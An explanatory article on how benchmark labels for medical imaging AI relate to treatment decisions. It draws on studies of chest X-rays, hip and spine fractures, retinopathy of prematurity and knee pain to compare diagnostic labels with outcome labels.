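# When Benchmark Labels in Medical Imaging AI Stand In for Treatment Decisions, and When They Do Not

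## How an image label relates to a treatment decision

Medical imaging AI is software that reads a radiograph, CT scan, mammogram or other medical image and usually returns a category, such as "cancer" or "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse). Hospitals could already choose among more than 200 commercial products for radiology in early 2023, according to *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024). Researchers compare these models largely through benchmarks, which are sets of images labeled in advance with the correct category. A doctor looking at the same image must decide whether to treat the patient, monitor, test further or do nothing, and the category is only one of the things she considers. Researchers disagree about how much a benchmark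 score reveals about that decision.

### How a benchmark is built

Benchmark builders start from a use, such as telling abnormal from normal chest X-rays in emergency patients, and collect images like those a model would process there. They then need a reference standard, the procedure for determining the right answer for each image. For a lung nodule, Sourlos and colleagues prefer a biopsy to show that it is malignant, or two years of follow-up to confirm that it is benign. Archives often hold neither, so builders commonly use a consensus or majority vote of expert readers instead. The resulting answer for each image is its benchmark label. Builders also hold out a test set of images not used in training, and the score summarises how well the model's output matches the labels on those images.

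*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling of REVEAL-CXR, a set of chest radiographs from the Radiological Society of North America. The team started with 13,735 radiographs and the radiologists' reports on them. A committee chose 12 labels, including pneumothorax, lung nodule and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). One language model extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and another mapped them to the labels. The team sampled 1,000 radiographs, and three of 17 chest radiologists checked the suggested labels against each image without seeing the report. For 381 radiographs, at least two of the three agreed with every suggested label. The team picked 200 of these, favouring rarer findings and images with several findings. It released 100 and reserved the other 100 for the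 society's own testing of models.

The set from Wei and colleagues is small and carefully built. Older chest collections are far larger but rougher. *CheXpert* (2019) has 224,316 radiographs and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) has 377,110, each with 14 labels that software extracted from radiology reports. But even Wei and colleagues list incomplete information on the patients' clinical conditions as one of their limitations.

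### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 radiographs, 100 of them with the label "pneumothorax", and a hypothetical model produces these counts:

| | Label: pneumothorax | Label: no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags pneumothorax | 90 | 45 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of labelled cases that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of images without the label that the model does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both depend on a cut-off, because most models return a number between 0 and 1 and someone has to choose the value above which an image is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a chosen cut-off, because the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every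 possible cut-off. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the label gets a higher number than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

These figures depend only on the model's output and the label, so the ten patients the model missed count the same whether they are comfortable or struggling to breathe.

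### Shape, disease and grade

*Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open imaging datasets and found that classification and segmentation (outlining a structure pixel by pixel) account for the largest share of images released over the past decade. Classification alone covers several kinds of label, some more closely tied to treatment decisions than others.

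A morphological label describes shape, size or pattern, such as "lung nodule" or "Garden type III", a complete break in the neck of the thighbone with the pieces partly shifted. A diagnostic label names a disease, such as pneumonia or breast cancer. A graded label puts the case on a scale of severity or suspicion. On BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, category 3 means "probably benign", with a chance of malignancy of no more than about 2%, and category 4A means a chance above 2% and up to 10%. Graded labels can correspond closely to an action. Doctors commonly monitor category 3 findings and generally take a tissue sample for category 4.

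These kinds of label overlap. Garden types run from I to IV, so they form a grade as well as a description, and pneumothorax is both something a radiologist sees and the name of a condition. Pneumonia is harder to classify because doctors diagnose it partly from fever, cough and blood tests. *CheXpert* includes it "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to mark images that suggest infection. Disease labels in *M3CoTBench* (2026), a test of step-by-step reasoning about medical images, raise the same difficulty because some came from older datasets and may rest on information that is not in the image.

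### One patient, from image to outcome

A hypothetical 24-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a sudden twinge in his chest. He gets a radiograph because of his symptoms, so patient-level factors (facts that bear on treatment but are not in the label) matter before there is an image. The radiograph shows a rim of air around the right lung. The label is "pneumothorax", a model gives it a score of 0.97, and the benchmark records a true positive.

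The image label "pneumothorax" does not settle the treatment, because it covers patients who may need very different care. In the *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease*, Roberts, Rahman and colleagues (2023) advise that doctors can consider conservative management "regardless of size" for a patient with a primary spontaneous pneumothorax (one without underlying lung disease) and no significant pain, breathlessness or physiological compromise. If the patient needs more than that, has good support at home and lives near a centre with the expertise, doctors should consider ambulatory treatment. Otherwise the options include drawing the air off with a needle or putting in a chest tube. For airline pilots and professional divers, doctors may also discuss surgery to prevent a recurrence. An older patient with severe chronic lung disease, whose condition worsened badly when the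 lung collapsed, might instead need a procedure that seals the lung to the chest wall.

The patient's preferences also matter at this point. Roberts and colleagues want doctors to discuss every option with the patient and find out the patient's main priority, and they grade all their recommendations on acute treatment as "conditional". The society uses this grade when risks and benefits are closely balanced, or when patients are likely to differ in what they value, so doctors should help each patient reach their own decision.

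After the decision, the man's lung may re-expand or collapse again, or the drain may cause an infection. The outcome depends on the treatment, his lungs and luck, and a correct reading of the first radiograph is a fairly distant cause.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to act before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 how sure they need to be. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has it: how much better that patient fares with treatment than without. Let *H* be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

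*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold, *T*:

*T* = *H* / (*B* + *H*) = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, *T* is 1/(1 + 9), and doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. If the benefit and harm are equal, they should treat only when disease is more likely than not.

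*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a further test, which has its own risks and errors. This creates two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change her decision. The same condition applies to an imaging model, since it is a test in this sense.

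What happens when the diagnosis is no longer in doubt? Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, take patients in whom ultrasound or lung imaging had confirmed a blood clot and who had already completed 6 or 12 months of anticoagulant treatment. In the trial that supplies their numbers, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those who took the drug rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug also added 4.8 percentage points of bleeding risk. With the diagnosis certain, the quantity to weigh is the patient's risk of another clot, and continuing the drug makes sense when that risk exceeds

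*w* × 0.048 / 0.812

where *w* is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot. For someone who dreads them equally, *w* is 1 and the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some rate a clot 22 times worse than a bleed, and for them it falls to 0.3%. So take two patients with the same scan result and the same 5% risk of recurrence. The one who dreads both equally should stop the drug, and the one with the more common view should go on taking it. No improvement in reading the scan could tell them apart.

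### Decision-sufficient labels

This suggests a test for labels. Write ℓ for the label and *z* for everything else about the patient that bears on treatment, preferences included. Let *a*\*(ℓ, *z*) be the action with the best expected result given both, and *a*\*(ℓ) the action with the best expected result given the label alone. The label is decision-sufficient if

*a*\*(ℓ, *z*) = *a*\*(ℓ) for every *z* that occurs among patients with that label.

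In words, once the doctor knows the label, nothing else about the patient can change the best treatment.

A label can be decision-sufficient even if age or frailty changes a patient's risk or the size of the benefit, as long as the best action stays the same. In the threshold formula, *p* is 1 when the label is accurate and positive, so the term with *H* drops out and the doctor should treat whenever *B* is above zero. With two options, treat or don't, an accurate positive label is therefore decision-sufficient when *B* is positive for every patient with that label, or negative for every one. If treatment helps some of these patients and harms others, the label is not decision-sufficient, however accurate it is. A calculation that uses one average *B* for all patients cannot show this.

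Whether a label can stand in for a treatment decision also depends on which action is being considered. Anastasio (2026), in *Beyond Algorithms*, calls medical imaging labels frequently imperfect proxies for clinical goals, but accepts that benchmark gains can carry over where the benchmark task and the clinical aim are tightly coupled. His example is triage, in which a model flags studies for faster human review. A "pneumothorax" label may nearly settle whether a radiologist should read a film next, but still leave open whether the patient needs a drain. Medical evidence can also change how closely a label matches a decision. The British Thoracic Society relied more on pneumothorax size in its previous guideline, from 2010, than it does now, so a size label was closer to the treatment decision then.

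A further complication is that a model predicts a label rather than observing it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through a hypothetical mammogram to which a model gives a 70% chance of BI-RADS category 3 and a 30% chance of 4A. If 1% of category 3 lesions and 6% of 4A lesions are malignant, the chance of cancer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. The most likely label is category 3, "probably benign", but the risk is above the 2% ceiling that defines that category. If the model instead gave a 90% chance of category 3 and a 10% chance of 4A, the risk would be 1.5%, below the ceiling.

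They prove that the top label alone leads to the same decision as the full set of probabilities if the top category's risk is far enough from the threshold. The distance must exceed the total probability the model assigns to the other categories, multiplied by the largest gap in risk between any of them and the top category. In the example, this product is 1.5 percentage points at 70% confidence, which is more than the one-point distance to the threshold, so the same decision is not guaranteed. At 90% confidence, the product falls to half a point, which is small enough to guarantee it.

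Their way of carrying the probabilities forward assumes that, within a category, the patient's other information does not alter the risk. Humpherys and Jones call this assumption rigidity and show that it can fail. Rigidity differs from decision-sufficiency because risk can vary a good deal within a label without changing anyone's best treatment. Two patients at identical risk can also need different treatments because they want different things.

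### Wrong labels and irrelevant labels

The usual complaint about benchmark labels is label noise, meaning that some labels are wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that standard scores such as AUC presuppose a correct expert answer to compare with, which is a strong assumption. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images from two large public collections and agreed with only 20% to 40% of the pneumothorax labels. Some of that disagreement probably arose because pneumothorax is hard to see on a frontal film and readers vary, rather than because the images were mislabelled.

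A label can also be correct but of no use for the treatment decision. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films, has both incorrect labels and labels of this kind. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) inspected samples from each of its categories. Of the images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, 86% showed air under the skin, or subcutaneous emphysema. Those labels were wrong because the labelling software had confused the two terms. The pneumothorax labels were 90% correct, but 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain already in place, often with no visible lung collapse. These patients did have a pneumothorax, but it had already been treated. Oakden-Rayner asks what a model could learn from such images other than the appearance of chest drains.

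Among the images without a drain, where the treatment decision was presumably still open, only 60% of the labels were correct. He relabelled 50 images per category, so if 80% of those also showed a drain, the 60% figure rests on about ten images and could easily be some way off. The lower accuracy is still worrying, because the respectable overall figure came mostly from patients for whom the label no longer mattered.

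More readers, or a better reference standard such as CT, will reduce label noise, but even perfect relabelling of ChestX-ray14 would leave patients who already have a chest drain in the positive class. A benchmark for emergency use would have to exclude those patients or label them separately. Even then, the X-ray would not show whether the 24-year-old man is short of breath.

### Five views of what to measure

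Researchers disagree about how to deal with the gap between an image label and a treatment decision. Some think diagnosis is still the right target, and that the model should get the finding right and leave the rest of the treatment decision to the doctor. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue for using outcomes. They object that developers train and test medical AI on human opinions and written guidelines, with too little data on what happened to real patients after treatment. Others would use treatment decisions as the labels, so that a model answers "operate" or "monitor" instead of "fracture". Decision analysts would keep the diagnostic label but weigh errors by their consequences, using net benefit, a measure that includes the treatment threshold in the score. Still others think no score on stored images is enough, and that researchers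 have to test whether patients fare better when their doctors use the model.

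## The view that diagnosis is the right target

The case for diagnostic labels starts from how radiologists already work. A radiologist reports a displaced break in the neck of the thighbone, and a surgeon who knows that the patient is 84, has heart failure and walked to the shops last week decides how to treat it. If a model takes over part of the radiologist's job and the surgeon still decides on treatment, a benchmark should test how well the model does the radiologist's part.

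### Why separate the finding from the decision

A doctor can combine a finding with what she knows about the patient, provided she knows how far to trust the finding, and benchmark scores give her a rough idea of that. The hypothetical pneumothorax model in the previous section flagged 90% of the films with the label and 5% of the films without it, so a flag is 18 times as likely when the condition is present. The odds of disease after a flag are therefore

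odds before the flag × 0.90 / 0.05

Suppose a clinician puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 5% in a patient with a mild cough and at 40% in a patient with sudden chest pain. If the model flags both patients' images, the chances rise to about 49% and 92%. If treatment made sense only above 60%, she would treat the patient with chest pain and investigate the patient with the cough further. The model's output is the same for both patients and doesn't require their symptoms as input.

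It is better for this purpose if the model is not given the patient's symptoms. If it had already used them to reach its answer, the doctor would be counting them twice. Akbarian, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model*, list their hip-fracture classifier's lack of medical history, symptoms and examination findings as a limitation, but add that it could also make for a less biased evaluation. The arithmetic holds only if the model is equally accurate in both patients, which may be false if the one in pain has a larger and more obvious collapse.

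Findings also stay valid when treatment rules change. *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used images from patients diagnosed at a Seoul hospital between 2003 and 2023. Surgeons have traditionally treated less displaced femoral neck fractures with internal fixation, holding the broken bone together with screws or similar hardware. Some now prefer arthroplasty, which replaces part or all of the joint. In a survey of 155 surgeons, *When would orthopaedic surgeons perform arthroplasty for a femoral neck fracture* (De Maria Prieto, Patterson and colleagues, 2025), 36% reported replacing the joint in at least half of their minimally displaced cases. A fracture that was Garden type I in 2003 is still Garden type I, even though a benchmark label of "fix with screws" from that year might now need revising.

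A finding is also easier to check than a decision. Two readers can classify the same film independently, and a better scan can sometimes show which of them was right, but no scan can show in the same way that a patient should have had a hip replacement. Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For Garden types read from a frontal X-ray, Yang and colleagues cite poor kappas, between 0.03 and 0.56. They therefore had two orthopaedic specialists assign the labels from three-dimensional CT, and used the model to predict those labels from X-rays alone.

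### Spine fractures and the operations that followed

Some findings also come with a treatment recommendation, because doctors designed the categories to guide treatment. AO Spine, an international association of spine surgeons, has a classification of this kind for fractures of the middle and lower back. Type A fractures are compression injuries. Type B fractures damage the tension band, the structures that stop the spine from being pulled apart. In type C, one part of the spine has shifted relative to the next. Doctors assign points for the type of fracture and add more for nerve damage and certain other features, such as a suspected but uncertain ligament injury. A total of 3 or less favours treatment without surgery, 6 or more favours surgery, and 4 or 5 leaves the choice open.

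In *The AO Spine TL Injury Classification System Drives Clinical Decision Making*, Buyukayten, Ridderikhof and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 553 adults who came to a Dutch trauma centre with a recent fracture between October 2016 and June 2021. Surgeons operated on 30% of them. The table compares their figures with the points for each fracture shape given by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability and reproducibility of the modified thoracolumbar injury classification and severity score*. The group sizes for A4, B1 and C, and the number of operations in the second row, are approximate because they were calculated from percentages.

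| Class | Points for shape | Recommendation from shape alone | Patients | Operated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0–A3, up to an incomplete burst of the vertebra | 0–3 | No surgery | 376 | 20 |
| A4, complete burst, and B1, tension-band injury mainly through bone | 5 | Doctor's choice | 80 | about 60 |
| B2–B3, other tension-band injuries | 6–7 | Surgery | 81 | 70 |
| C, displacement | 8 | Surgery | 16 | 16 |

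For 473 of the 553 patients, there was a treatment recommendation based on the shape of the fracture, and doctors followed it in 442 cases (93%). Buyukayten and colleagues report that adherence ranged from 86.4% for B2–B3 fractures to 100% for some other classes. They also found an odds ratio for surgery of 31.7 (95% confidence interval 13 to 76) for A4 fractures compared with A0–A3 fractures, after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, the cause and overall severity of the injury, and the number of fractures. The odds of surgery in the A0–A3 group were about 1 to 18. Multiplying by 31.7 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a probability of roughly 64%.

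This is probably about as close as a label of shape can come to a treatment decision, and it is good evidence for the diagnostic view. The 31 patients whose doctors departed from the recommendation are just as informative, because the doctors were mostly adjusting for something that the shape leaves out, which is the doctor's role in the division of labour. Of the 81 patients with B2–B3 fractures, 11 had no operation. Most of these 11 were 75 or older and had several other problems, such as heart disease or poor bone quality. One had a haematoma and blood that was slow to clot. The 20 patients who had surgery for an A0–A3 fracture had nerve damage, an unstable fracture or both.

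The odds ratio is harder to interpret. Buyukayten and colleagues could not adjust it for nerve damage, because too few patients had any. Yet every A4 patient who had surgery had nerve damage, a piece of bone displaced into the spinal canal, or both. Perhaps the surgeons were responding mainly to these problems, and A4 fractures cause more of them. The hospital's records did not always include neurological status or the other features that add points, so the study could not establish whether doctors had used the full score. It also found no sign that age or other illness changed the link between A4 and surgery, but with only about 46 A4 patients it could easily have missed such an effect.

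There is also some circularity, because the treating doctors usually assigned the class themselves and then chose the treatment with the patient. A surgeon who had already decided to operate might have leaned towards the more severe class. The study measured what doctors did, but not whether patients who received the recommended treatment fared better. Surgeons in different parts of the world also disagree about A4 fractures, so high adherence at one Dutch centre may partly reflect local habit.

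Spine surgeons do not always agree on the class, which is a further difficulty for a model. Wu and colleagues had six of them score 100 patients twice, four weeks apart. Kappa between surgeons was 0.706 for the shape of the fracture and 0.736 for the resulting recommendation on surgery. Some disagreements about shape do not affect the recommendation. Confusing A1 with A2 only changes the score from 1 to 2, but confusing A3 with A4 changes it from 3 to 5, which turns a recommendation against surgery into an open choice. If most disagreements had left the recommendation unchanged, we would expect agreement on surgery to be clearly higher than agreement on shape, but it was only slightly higher. This comparison is only suggestive, because kappas for scales with different numbers of categories are not strictly comparable. The patients were also all between 25 and 55, and Wu and colleagues excluded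 fractures due to osteoporosis, so the sample had none of the older patients for whom the Dutch doctors most often set the recommendation aside.

### Merging hip fractures that need the same operation

If a classification has more categories than there are treatments, a benchmark can merge the categories that lead to the same treatment. Akbarian and colleagues did this for hip fractures. They trained a neural network on 6,361 X-rays from a Stockholm hospital and tested it on 343 examinations that two senior orthopaedic surgeons had classified using AO-OTA, a standard scheme that sorts fractures by bone, region and pattern. Its type A hip fractures run through the trochanteric region, just below the neck of the thighbone, and its type B fractures run through the neck itself.

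They merged class A12 with class B3, although the two belong to different regions, because surgeons treat them the same way. They merged A22, A23 and A33 for the same reason. They also added details they considered clinically relevant that the standard scheme lacks, such as whether the greater trochanter, a bony knob at the top of the thighbone, had broken off.

Merging categories makes most sense where experts cannot reliably tell them apart. The two surgeons agreed very well on whether a fracture was type A (kappa 0.88) or type B (0.96), but their kappas were only 0.36 for A22, 0.27 for A23 and 0.44 for A33. A benchmark that scored these three classes separately would partly measure how well the model predicted the way two surgeons had settled their disagreements, which would not affect the choice of implant. For the merged groups, Akbarian and colleagues report AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97,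 though the figures in their text and table differ slightly. The groups had only 15 and 34 cases, so the estimates are rough.

They still trained the model on the detailed categories, because they found it learned better that way, and merged them only to report the results. Keeping the detailed labels also makes it easier to adapt when treatment changes. If surgeons later start treating A33 differently from A22, someone can regroup the detailed labels in a few minutes instead of relabeling every image, which would be necessary if only the merged category existed.

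The merged label still omits the patient's general condition. Knowing that a fracture is A22, A23 or A33 helps a surgeon choose an implant, but she must still find out whether the patient is fit for an operation and wants one.

### Undisplaced and displaced fractures of the femoral neck

The four Garden types fall into two groups, undisplaced (I and II) and displaced (III and IV). Yang and colleagues explain that displacement tends to damage the vessels that run along the neck of the thighbone and supply blood to its head. The head may then die even if the surgeon fixes the break well. Surgeons therefore usually fix undisplaced fractures and replace the joint in displaced ones.

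Yang and colleagues had CT-based labels for 1,588 patients. Their best combination of networks separated undisplaced from displaced fractures with 90.6% accuracy, and with 88.4% accuracy on 100 patients from a second hospital. It was only about 70% accurate in telling type III from type IV, which would considerably lower its score on a benchmark with four Garden types. But according to Yang and colleagues, the choice of operation for a displaced fracture depends mainly on age, bone quality and the stability of the fracture. Most confusions between types III and IV would therefore not matter to the patient. The mistakes that would matter are among the 9.4% of cases in which the model confused displaced and undisplaced fractures. Their figures work out to roughly 95 of 1,142 displaced fractures classified as undisplaced and about 55 of 446 undisplaced fractures classified as displaced.

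Even when grouped, the Garden types may not show whether the head of the bone has tilted backwards, because Garden defined them on a frontal X-ray, where the tilt is hard to see. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backward tilt of 20 degrees or more predicted that patients would need another operation. When they gave their networks a side view as well, accuracy rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, although it fell slightly for two of the networks.

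In a survey by De Maria Prieto and colleagues, surgeons' treatment choices varied with both the tilt of the fracture and the patient. The researchers showed surgeons a single X-ray of an undisplaced fracture and described several patients who might have it. For a healthy, active 65-year-old woman, 52% would accept only fixation and 9% only a replacement. For a 90-year-old woman with a walking frame and severe illness, the figures were 31% and 30%. In both cases, the other surgeons would have let a randomised trial decide. When the surgeons saw an X-ray with some backward tilt, the share who would accept only a replacement rose to 47% for the younger woman and 64% for the older one.

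So a better description of the fracture would change many decisions, and so would knowing more about the patient. When asked what influences their choice in such fractures, 83% of the surgeons named age, 76% mobility before the injury and 62% osteoporosis. Only a quarter of those invited took part, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. *A Comparison of Internal Fixation and Hemiarthroplasty for Nondisplaced Femoral Neck Fractures* (Xamza, Jamileh and colleagues, 2026) found only four randomised trials, with 454 patients in total, and describes the best treatment for this group as still debated.

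The rule of treating displaced fractures with arthroplasty is firmer, but dementia complicates it. In *Arthroplasty versus internal fixation for displaced femoral neck fractures in older patients*, Jensen, Gundtoft and colleagues (2026) studied 3,161 Danish patients aged 70 or over who had both dementia and a displaced fracture. Of these, 930 (29%) had fixation instead. After adjustment for differences recorded in the registries, 7.6% of the fixation group had another operation within a year, against 13% of the arthroplasty group. Mortality was also somewhat lower, at 43% against 47%.

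The Danish figures show that many surgeons recognize a fracture as displaced and still choose fixation, but they don't show that fixation is better for these patients. The registries did not record frailty or the severity of dementia, and a failed fixation can go unnoticed in someone who cannot describe the pain. Danish surgeons also often used uncemented implants, which may have raised the number of repeat operations after arthroplasty. Two earlier Swedish trials in patients with severe cognitive impairment found the reverse, with repeat operations in 23% to 33% of patients after fixation and about 3% after a cemented replacement.

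### Treatment-requiring retinopathy of prematurity

In eye care, a diagnostic label can indicate that a patient needs treatment. Retinopathy of prematurity is an abnormal growth of retinal blood vessels in babies born early, and it can blind them. Doctors describe it by its location, its stage and whether the vessels are swollen and twisted enough to count as "plus" disease. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases* (2024) describes plus disease as severe and in need of prompt treatment.

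Certain combinations of these findings make up "type 1" disease, which is what "treatment-requiring" usually means. The definition comes from the Early Treatment for Retinopathy of Prematurity trial, which compared treating high-risk eyes early with waiting until they met an older, more severe threshold. For one model listed in *Deep Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis and Staging of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2026), four ophthalmologists labelled the test images according to the international classification of the disease, this trial and an earlier treatment trial.

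Garden had to rely on surgeons to connect his types with an operation. Here a randomised comparison determined the line between the categories, so there is evidence that treatment helps, on average, on one side of it. This much stronger link may make the label nearly sufficient for deciding whether to treat now or wait. The label is less useful for choosing a treatment. The main options are laser and an injection into the eye, and a very sick baby may not tolerate the sedation or anaesthesia that laser often requires. The parents' ability to bring the baby back also matters, because injections require long follow-up.

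The durability argument is weaker for this label. "Treatment-requiring" referred to more severe disease before the trial than after it, so an old label might now be wrong even though the image has not changed. As with the hip fractures, the remedy is to record location, stage and plus disease separately and work out the treatment category from them.

The same images can serve more than one decision. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening*, Derks, Tekin and colleagues (2025) scored a model twice on 419 eye examinations from 66 Dutch infants. They first used type 1 disease as the label, which suits a decision about treatment. They also used a broader "more-than-mild" category that includes less severe disease, which suits a decision about which babies a specialist should see.

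### When the doctor cannot fill the gap

The main objection to the diagnostic view is that it depends on a doctor who can correct for what the label omits. This objection has some force. The doctor may not have the missing information, as the incomplete neurological records in the Dutch spine study suggest, or may have it and not use it. Akbarian and colleagues warn of automation bias, where clinicians rely too heavily on a decision-support system, and that clinicians' own judgement may suffer.

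Supporters can reply that doctors make such corrections all the time. The Dutch doctors withheld surgery from frail patients with B2–B3 fractures, and the surgeons in the survey gave different answers for the same X-ray. Supporters can also argue that a tool that returns "displaced fracture" makes it clear that the doctor still has to choose a treatment, whereas one that returns "replace the hip" may lead the doctor to stop thinking. This is plausible, and it would mean that a diagnostic label is safer than a more ambitious one because it leaves more out. But none of these doctors was working from a model's output, and the Dutch ones had mostly classified the fractures themselves. Their behaviour shows that doctors can override a category, though not whether they would do so as readily when a model with an AUC of 0.99 supplies it.

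The reply also works better for some omissions than for others. A label can safely leave out dementia or a weak heart, because the surgeon learns about them by meeting the patient. But backward tilt of the femoral head is in the image, and a surgeon who relies on the model's "undisplaced" label will discover the tilt only if she examines the side view herself, in which case the model has saved her little work. In this case, the objection is an argument for better diagnostic labels, which could include the tilt. Supporters of the diagnostic view would presumably welcome that.

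Screening without a specialist is the hardest case, because the specialist sees only the patients who are referred. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* (2026) describes a study by Young and colleagues in which an autonomous classifier read smartphone images of premature babies' retinas. It caught every case of treatment-requiring disease, with a specificity of 58.6%. Human graders reached 83.5% at the same sensitivity. Out of 1,000 babies who did not need treatment, the classifier would refer 414 to a specialist and the human graders 165. The specialist can correct those false alarms when she examines the babies, but she may not see a baby whom the classifier wrongly clears until the next screening, if there is one.

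## The view that patient outcomes should be the label

A model can find nearly every lesion in a test set and still be poor at finding the dangerous ones. Oren, Gersh and Bhatt (2020) object that studies of imaging AI usually define success as detecting a lesion, and ignore the lesion's type and how aggressive it is. Suppose a test set holds 100 cancers, 60 that would never cause harm and 40 that are aggressive. Model A finds 58 of the harmless cancers and 26 of the aggressive ones, so its sensitivity is 84%. Model B finds 42 and 38, so its sensitivity is 80%. Model A scores higher, although it misses 14 aggressive cancers and model B misses two.

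Oren and colleagues also worry that such scores encourage overdiagnosis, the detection of real disease that would never have harmed the patient, a familiar problem in prostate and breast cancer. A model that detects very minor changes may look more sensitive, but some of its extra findings will be false alarms and others will be harmless disease. Oren and colleagues want researchers to choose clinically important endpoints, and suggest survival, symptoms and the need for treatment. Survival and symptoms happen to the patient, but someone has to judge the need for treatment, so that endpoint still depends on expert opinion.

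### Learning from patients instead of experts

Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has a more basic objection to expert labels. In his slides *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, he argues that algorithms "should learn from nature, not humans". He said in a 2023 keynote, reported in *SIIM* (Allegretto, 2023), that this is because experts bring human bias to their readings and medical knowledge is incomplete.

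If radiologists overlook some sign of disease, a model that copies them perfectly will overlook it too. A benchmark that uses their readings as labels cannot reveal the problem, since the model and the labels are wrong in the same places. It can even hide an improvement, because a model that detects the sign will lose points for it.

Obermeyer's main example is osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity on X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which Obermeyer notes dates from 1957 and was originally studied in coal miners in Lancashire, England. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, in which case surgery would be the wrong remedy, or it might come from damage in the knee that the grade misses.

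### The knee pain study

In 2021 Obermeyer, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and three co-authors published a study designed to tell these explanations apart. They used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and answered questions used to score the pain in each knee from 0 (worst) to 100 (no pain). The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the participants to predict this score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the other 1,295.

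The network was also trained to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored. The team added these targets to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns, so even this leading example of an outcome label used some expert readings.

The team then tested how much of the pain gap between social groups each measure of severity could explain. Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, whereas adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

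| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by the radiologist's grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the team retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. The new label is the most likely reason for the considerable gain that remained even without Black patients in the training data.

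The results could affect who gets a knee replacement, because surgeons more often operate on patients with worse grades. The team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for surgery if the pain is severe and the grade is 3 or 4. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the team replaced the grade with the network's prediction and kept the total number of "severe" knees the same, 22% qualified. The share of Black patients' knees that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

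The team called this analysis speculative. They did not observe how surgeons made their decisions, and they could not test how patients would fare if surgeons used the network. The purpose of the prediction is also unclear, since a surgeon can find out how much a knee hurts by asking the patient. An X-ray model would add important information if it predicted which painful knees a replacement would relieve, but the team knew of no trial showing that the benefit of surgery varies with the appearance of the X-ray.

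It is also uncertain how much of the pain comes from the knee. "The pain is in the knee," co-author Jure Leskovec says in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021). Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, are more cautious, noting that the team assumed a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. An X-ray can predict pain without showing what causes it. Heavy manual work, for example, might both leave marks on the joint and make the same damage hurt more.

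The team ruled out some simpler explanations. The network still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it was detecting body weight or the clinic that took the image. But it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. UNC School of Medicine summarised a news report on the study that pointed to wider psychological and social causes, such as stress from systemic racism. Both explanations may well be partly right.

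### Changing the task

The team used a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs. Their main innovation was to change what it predicted. Anastasio calls this conceptual innovation, as opposed to algorithmic innovation, which improves performance on an already defined task. He argues that predicting a diagnosis may be of limited value when doctors already have it from other tests. Imaging could then do more good by helping doctors judge a patient's prognosis or response to treatment.

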